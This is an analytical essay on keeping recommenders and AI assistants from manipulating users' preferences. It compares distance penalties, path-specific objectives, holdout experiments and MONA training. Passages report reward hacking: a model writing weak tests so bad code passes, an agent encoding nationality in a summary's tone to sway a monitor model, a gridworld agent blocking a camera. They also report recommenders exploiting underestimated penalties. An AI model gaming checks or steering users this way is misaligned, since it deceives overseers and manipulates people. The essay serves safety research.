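The model slightly overestimated the small shifts and greatly underestimated the large ones. It underestimated D by about 40% for one unpenalized recommender and by almost 60% for the other. The penalty is therefore least reliable for the recommenders that shift preferences most, where a safety measure is most needed.

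The training data were also unusually helpful. In the 10,000 simulated histories, about 40% of the slates were exactly what the random recommender would have shown. Companies' logs come mostly from recommenders built to maximize engagement, so they would provide far less evidence of how preferences change naturally. Carroll and colleagues expect that modeling real people will require more data, and more varied data, because people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world.

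### Training against a faulty estimate

An error that does little harm in an evaluation can do more in training, because training favors whatever scores well. Suppose a recommender can either leave its users mostly alone, which gives an engagement of 5 and a D of 1, or steer them, which gives an engagement of 8 and a true D of 8. The model estimates the D from steering at 5, about as far off as in the second row of the table. With a weight of ½ on D, leaving users alone scores 4.5. Steering them scores 5.5 with the estimated D but only 4 with the true D, so training picks the worse option.

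A heavier penalty weight would solve this example. But it would not stop a recommender that found a way to influence people that the model estimated as no shift, because the penalty would be zero at any weight. The more policies a system can try, the more likely it is to find such a way. Even if the errors were random, choosing the policy with the highest estimated score would favour overestimates. Among 1,000 equally good policies whose estimated scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the one with the highest estimate looks on average about 3.2 points better than it is.

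The recommender could also change the estimated baseline. In Carroll and colleagues' training procedure, the model re-estimates a user's initial preferences at every step from her choices so far, all made from slates that the recommender picked. If the recommender converted a sports fan to politics within a few visits, the model's estimate might shift toward her having always liked politics, which would reduce the penalty. Exact inference would account for the slates, so they would not bias its estimates on average, but they might bias a network trained on other recommenders' logs. Farquhar and colleagues require a baseline that does not depend on the agent's actions. An estimate that keeps updating does not meet that condition, although the user's true initial preferences do. The designer could freeze the estimate before the recommender first acts, but a new user has no clicks to estimate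 from.

The published figures contain one small hint of this kind of problem. The penalized recommender trained on the model scored higher than the one trained on the users by the model's estimate (15.15 to 14.87), but lower by the true rules (15.52 to 16.05). The gap is slight, but it could be larger for a company's recommender, which would search much harder than these small ones did.

### What a control group measures

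Experiments on people don't need the choice rule. If researchers randomly keep some people away from a system, the average change in that group estimates how the others would have changed on average without it. That average doesn't show how any one person would have changed without the system.

Suppose an experiment finds that 30% of students become vegetarians within a year, both with and without a recipe app. The app may have influenced nobody, or it may have dissuaded the 30% who would have given up meat and converted a different 30%, changing 60% of its users. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases. If 40% of students with the app became vegetarians instead, the share it changed could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

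The result also depends heavily on what the control group gets instead. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

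The control group here also used a chatbot for eight weeks, so the result measures what the covert instruction added to ordinary use. Any effect that ordinary use had on all three groups cancels out. *The AI's Poker Face (2026)*, an experiment with spoken conversations, suggests that ordinary use can have such an effect. Its AI systems shifted people's opinions even without instructions to persuade, compared with people who did not talk to an AI. An unmodified chatbot is a sensible control for a study of covert persuasion, but a natural baseline estimated from its users may already include some of the chatbot's influence.

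The same experiment shows how hard it would be to detect a small effect in one person. Opinions in its control group were very stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between the first and second measurements, but that still leaves unexplained movement of about 0.34 standard deviations per person. If opinions vary as much in other settings, the covert chatbot's average effect was a tenth of this ordinary movement, and the open conversation's effect was only slightly larger than it.

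Averaging over large groups reduces the noise. A plain comparison of two groups would need about 13,600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034, or perhaps 1,600 if researchers adjusted for earlier opinions as stable as those. A platform has enough users for either, but it would still learn only the average effect.

### Switching a system off doesn't bring the baseline back

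A control group drawn from existing users has another limitation, because the system may already have influenced its members. X lets users choose between a newest-first feed and one ranked by an algorithm. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users to one or the other for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one made users' answers on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but switching from the algorithmic feed to the newest-first one had no significant effect on their views.

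Gauthier and colleagues' explanation for the second result is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them once it was off. By the end of the study, the newest-first feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm held, or would have held, 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not switched. Even an unranked feed can therefore carry an earlier algorithm's influence, and a designer who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the algorithm had influenced nobody.

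Turning the system off now gives what Carroll and colleagues call the "future" baseline, but a penalty needs their "counterfactual" baseline, which starts from the first visit. The X experiment is imperfect evidence for the gap between them because people had chosen their original feeds, and those on the newest-first feed were older and more educated. The results held after reweighting the groups to match on such traits, but Gauthier and colleagues can't exclude hidden differences, such as a stronger wish for control.

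A company could try to estimate the baseline without an experiment by comparing users who chose different settings. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* tests such estimates against randomized trials in four cases and finds them a poor substitute.

Deactivation studies come closer to a world without the system. Before the 2020 US election, researchers recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University. Some left the platform for six weeks and a control group left for one, so that the act of deactivating would not itself explain the difference. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving Facebook improved an index of emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. Matthew Gentzkow told PsyPost that the effects on political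 attitudes were "remarkably small", but that six weeks was too short to show much about long-term use. Zengin's *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything*, a later field experiment with 4,971 people during the 2024 election, also found minimal effects of Facebook. It is hard to conclude from these results that the platforms are harmless, because if years of use had changed people permanently, six weeks away would show little effect, just as turning off X's algorithm did.

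Some effects of AI conversations last for weeks. Walter (2025) reports in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* that a chatbot reduced polarization by 20 percentage points in one experiment and that the effect lasted a month. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but conversations meant to strengthen those views failed to do so. A penalty on a companion chatbot, however, would need a baseline covering years.

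The cleanest way to estimate the baseline would be a permanent holdout, a random sample of new users who never receive the recommender. Platforms do run holdouts, though usually to measure how a feature affects the business. Drecksler, in *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble*, summarizes a Bloomberg Businessweek report that TikTok withheld a safeguard from a tenth of its US users to see how much the safeguard reduced engagement. An internal review of a 16-year-old's account found that he had deliberately been left without the protections. TikTok said that the test was routine and that it has since changed how it runs such tests. Because the holdout group still had the recommender, the test could not show how preferences change naturally. It does illustrate the ethical problem with holdouts, which is that while the company collects its baseline, it is either withholding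 a helpful system from the holdout group or exposing everyone else to a harmful one.

### What experiments could add to a penalty

The most obvious use of a holdout is to check a learned model. A company could show random slates to a sample of new users and compare how their tastes drift with the model's predictions. This would expose a model that is badly wrong about natural change, but passing would not prove much. Carroll and colleagues' model predicted the average drift under the random feed quite accurately, and their estimates still missed 40% or more of D for the unpenalized recommenders. It is easier to predict how a population's tastes drift than to infer, from one user's history of manipulated clicks, what that user's tastes would have been without the manipulation.

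A designer might give up on estimating a baseline for each person and instead penalize the difference between the average user and the average member of the holdout. A recommender could then make large changes that cancel out. Suppose half of its users want sport and half want politics, and it turns each group into the other. The average and the number of people with each taste stay the same, so the penalty is zero even though every user has changed. Averages also concealed very large changes of belief in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

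Separate baselines for different kinds of people would catch the swap between sport and politics, because the baseline for sports fans would come from other sports fans. A holdout with 13,600 people for each of the 36 directions of taste in Carroll and colleagues' simulation would need about 490,000 users, which a large platform could set aside. The X study, with 4,965 participants, was too small to test such differences reliably, though its results suggest that the algorithm shifted Republicans and independents but had little effect on Democrats.

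Most of these experiments also measure opinions on a war or a policy, whereas a recommender's penalty depends on u_t, which describes how much someone values each item on offer. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs, emotions and preferences in a person's cognitive state, but the size of a shift in one is weak evidence of the size of a shift in another. On X, views of current events changed while party loyalty did not. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing against conspiracy theories greatly improved the practice social media posts people wrote afterwards. A chatbot arguing for the theories had little effect on posts, even though it raised belief as much as the other lowered it. A baseline inferred from posts would have missed that rise in belief almost entirely.

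The next large study also doesn't measure what participants want to read or watch. *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes an experiment in 23 countries in which people reduced their social media use for two weeks. The experiment measures news knowledge, exposure to hostility, attitudes between groups and well-being.

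That would not be difficult to measure. Researchers could occasionally show the holdout and the ordinary users the same unranked selection, with the option to pick nothing, and record what each group chose. Zhu and colleagues' Mirror framework does something similar with simulated users before any recommender reaches them. Repeating the measurement over several years would show how the tastes of people who were alike when they joined had diverged with and without the recommender. But the penalty for one sports fan would still use the average path of other sports fans, so if she would have come to love opera on her own, the recommender would lose reward for letting her.

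## Is it better to remove the incentive than to penalize the change?

A penalty is meant to outweigh what a recommender gains by changing its users, but it leaves that gain in place. The main alternative is to remove the gain. If users' new tastes never raise the recommender's score, training doesn't reward it for producing them, and the designer doesn't need a λ large enough to cancel the gain. Farquhar and colleagues developed this approach in 2022 and distinguished it from impact measures, which discourage a change whether or not the system would benefit from it.

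### Delicate state

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" divides the world into a robust part, which a designer can reward safely, and a delicate part, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are an example of the delicate part, because ranking them may be unethical and a deliberate attempt to distort them may well succeed. Delicate states also exist outside people's minds. For example, a trading system could profit by deliberately moving a market price, which the law may forbid.

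For a recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty, meaning how often they come back, as robust. They reason that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. This is debatable, since a compulsive habit of opening an app also counts as loyalty. They accept that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

### Cutting one path

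In a causal influence diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. A simple one for a recommender has two paths:

- recommendation → loyalty → later clicks
- recommendation → preferences → later clicks

The recommender can gain by controlling a user's preferences only if a path runs from its action through those preferences to its reward. Finding such a path shows only that the incentive may exist. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applies the same test to media recommenders.

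The path-specific objective removes the arrow from recommendation to preferences, though only in the calculation of the score. It gives an action a the score

Σ_t E[R(s_t(a, z^nat), z_t^nat)].

Here z_t^nat is the delicate state at step t if it follows its natural course, and s_t(a, z^nat) is everything else as it would develop after action a if the delicate state followed that course. In a simulator, the calculation has three steps:

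1. Estimate how the user's preferences would develop by default, using a trusted policy, an assumed rule or a fixed state.
2. Simulate the recommendation under consideration, but replace the user's preferences at every step with the ones from step 1.
3. Add up the reward, and choose the recommendation with the highest total.

If actions are scored by natural Bob's preferences, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at every step and doing nothing scores 10, so the system leaves him alone however far ahead it plans.

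At full weight, the penalty D also scores items by natural preferences. But the user picks items according to her actual preferences, so a recommender might gain indirectly by changing those preferences. The path-specific objective prevents this because it simulates her choices with natural preferences too.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is slow, and a person is standing on the short one, beside a river.

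| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person stayed on the path, so it counts the short way as blocked even if it pushes them, and the long way is its best option.

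A penalty greater than 9 would also work here. Farquhar and colleagues use a deduction of 11 as their reference for what a designer would want. But if the ice cream were worth 100, an agent facing that deduction would barge, while the path-specific agent would still take the long way.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. Once the person is in the river, the path-specific agent takes the short way, which raises its average reward from 1 to 1.43. The researchers regard this flexibility as an advantage. An agent penalized for every step the person spends off the path would have a reason to pull them out, if it could, but the path-specific agent has no such reason and leaves them in the river.

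### What happens to interference and offsetting

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that removing an incentive to change preferences does not create an incentive to preserve them. They think a designer should often want this, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

In the example of the music service whose listener is about to discover jazz, a penalty on distance from her initial taste made burying jazz worth 97 and letting her discover it worth 68. Under the path-specific objective, burying jazz is still worth 97, but letting her discover it is worth the full 100. This objective scores both actions using the same tastes, so interfering with her discovery only reduces engagement.

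Removing the incentive also removes the reason to offset the change. Suppose the opera assistant gets a reward of 5 when the woman finishes her course. Her new interest doesn't affect the score, so the assistant gains nothing by erasing it, and any effort spent doing so would be a loss.

But the designer can't reward the assistant for raising her interest in opera. The calculation holds that interest at 0.2 whatever the assistant teaches, so the assistant would never receive a reward for raising it to 0.6. The designer could instead reward completed lessons or reclassify her interest as robust. Reclassifying it would give the assistant an incentive to produce the interest by any means that worked.

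Removing the incentive also doesn't penalize side effects on people's preferences. The budgeting app that left a man fixated on his balance would have no reason to prevent the fixation or to ease it afterwards.

Accidents can be worse with people than with the ice cream. Suppose a system acting at random shows natural Bob a conspiracy theory, and he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If the natural course restarts from his present preferences, influenced Bob scores the current step, giving +100 to more conspiracy theories and −100 to doing nothing. The calculation assumes that he will recover by the next step either way, so later steps don't affect the choice. The system therefore shows him more, which keeps him influenced, and the same comparison recurs at the next step. Carroll and colleagues report this result for natural preferences when a system replans at every step.

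Bob therefore remains a conspiracy theorist even though the system has no incentive to keep him that way. A penalty measured from first contact could give the system a reason to let him recover. With λ = 200 and three steps left, letting him recover scores −280, while keeping him influenced scores −300.

### A test with a recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, small neural networks chose articles for a sample of users. Each click earned a reward of 1 and made that type of user more likely to return. By assumption, users also became more interested in whatever they saw.

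The networks trained in 20 parallel environments for 2,000 steps. Each learned to predict clicks at the current step, but every 10 steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This selection created the incentive to influence users, because a network that had made its users more predictable was more likely to survive. The researchers applied the path-specific objective only to the selection score.

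Over 100 random seeds, users' preferences drifted less under all three baselines than under ordinary selection. The trusted policy did slightly better than the assumed rule and the fixed state. Accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended.

However, the drift continued. Accurate recommenders caused more of it than a random one, because an accurate recommender shows a sports fan mostly sport, which narrows her interests further. This happens even if the recommender doesn't plan ahead or benefit from the narrower taste, so removing an incentive can leave much of the harm in place.

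The method therefore works only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box. It opens easily when pressed in the right spots, but someone could fumble with it or use it as a mallet without opening it. If people's preferences are like this, removing the motive to manipulate them is enough.

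They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also describe an unstable case, in which the content that most interests someone, given her present view of the world, might also radicalize her. A recommender that served her interests would then radicalize her even though it gained nothing from doing so. One such case can prove that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings meet the stability condition, so their own definition of an influence incentive includes influence that is only a by-product.

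### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues had earlier tried to remove the same incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of an environment. With rotation, if a recommender makes its users easier to predict, the next recommender to serve them benefits instead.

They first tested this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1, so an agent trained to consider only its current reward should always defect. Ordinary learners almost always did. But selection among many learners often produced agents that cooperated, even though each learner's training ignored the future. Rotation reduced cooperation to near its original level in most settings, but with 10 learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of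 the time.

Rotation did not work well in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues later found that it initially reduced drift by slowing learning, but then made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift became larger.

### Does a shorter horizon help?

Since the gain from changing people usually comes later, a designer might simply make the system plan less far ahead. Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows how this can go wrong. In this version, with invented numbers, a single piece of clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned for good:

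| Reader | Reward for news | Reward for clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2 | 3 |
| Disillusioned | 1 | 0 |

A recommender that considers only the current visit starts with clickbait and earns 3, then earns 1 from news on every later visit, for a total of 12 over ten visits. One that plans at least two visits ahead each time keeps showing the reader news and earns 20. Here the longer horizon protects the reader because the recommender earns less after losing her trust.

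A path-specific recommender whose default is news does as badly as the short-sighted one. It calculates as if the reader's trust will survive whatever it shows her, so clickbait scores higher than news however far ahead it plans. The path-specific objective removes the incentive to preserve trust along with the incentive to exploit preferences.

Longer horizons can also be dangerous. YouTube explored them partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues warn that making users addicted might become worthwhile for a recommender that can plan further ahead. A single threshold does not always separate safe horizons from unsafe ones. In one of their examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing the user gives −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

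It can also be hard to make a system short-sighted. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, the agents used Q-learning, a standard learning method, set to ignore all future reward, and there was no selection among learners. In three of five runs, they still cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that had just cooperated tended to cooperate again, so the method credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had earned.

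### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A more recent method keeps the short horizon and has an overseer supply the foresight. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the reward for its current action plus an approval score, the overseer's judgment of how useful that action will be later. They prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. In a recommender, this would remove the gain from making a user easier to please next month. An overseer who foresaw the loss of trust could also prevent clickbait in the example above by deducting more than 1 for it.

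In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA received less reward but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Approval must depend on the overseer's forecast, not on what happens afterward. When the researchers instead based approval on the results after a frozen model finished the task, the cheating returned. In a loan-review task, the agent learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, which swayed the frozen model's decision. Likewise, if a recommender's approval were based on the user's satisfaction a month later, the recommender would have an incentive to change what satisfied her.

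MONA does not prevent manipulation that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering the person who gives the approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) illustrates the risk with preference models, which score replies when companies train AI assistants. One such model sometimes gave higher scores to replies that could disempower the user, for instance by making a value judgment for her, although it did not strongly prefer them overall. If approval mostly reflects how satisfied a user is at that moment, it may miss slower effects on her.

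A good overseer may also be hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies a gridworld where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original project's data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA with a perfect overseer, it never cheated and completed the task properly in 99.9% of cases. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. With the best calibrated version, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to insufficient training in small pilot runs. None of the MONA experiments included a user whose preferences could change.

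### What each approach has to know

A distance penalty and a path-specific objective both need an estimate of the user's natural preferences. The penalty also needs a measure of how far her preferences have moved and a value for λ. The path-specific objective needs neither, but it does require knowing how everything else would respond to a recommendation if her preferences developed as though she had never received it. This is harder to observe, because no experiment can put a user in both conditions at once. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single step, so a designer has to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions.

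Errors in the estimate of natural preferences may do less damage under the path-specific objective than under a penalty. A recommender trained with a penalty can score higher by causing shifts that the model underestimates. Under the path-specific objective, a wrong estimate leads to poor recommendations, which may change the user as a by-product, but the change does not raise the recommender's score. This holds only if the estimate does not depend on the recommender's actions.

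The two approaches therefore suit different dangers. The path-specific objective is stronger against influence that a system would seek out for its own gain, because it works however large that gain is. A penalty is stronger against harmful by-products if it can measure them, but it may also reward the system for undoing changes that people want to keep.

### Can they be combined?

Subtracting a distance penalty from the path-specific score would combine the two approaches, but it restores the system's incentive to control the user's preferences. The penalty adds a causal path that runs from the recommendation through those preferences to the score. With the inaction baseline and λ at 10, the opera assistant's totals are again −15 for leaving the interest alone and +1 for erasing it.

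Penalizing each action for its own forecast effect would avoid rewarding the reversal. In the clickbait example, a penalty above 1 for destroying the reader's trust would make news the better choice. The designer would have to apply the penalty one action at a time, because a system that planned across several penalties could reduce the later ones by first changing how the user responds. The penalty would also apply to lessons the user wants and to repairs, and the designer would again have to choose λ. For the system to release influenced Bob after an accident, the penalty would have to exceed 200 per step.

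A company could also train a recommender with the path-specific objective and measure the distance separately, as an audit. Kanwal and Tran's limit on total preference change could serve as the threshold for withdrawing the recommender. The audit would detect preference changes that arise as by-products, without training the recommender to reverse them. However, if the company trained many versions and kept whichever scored best on the audit, it would be selecting for that score. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection alone brought back an incentive that each learner's own training had hidden.
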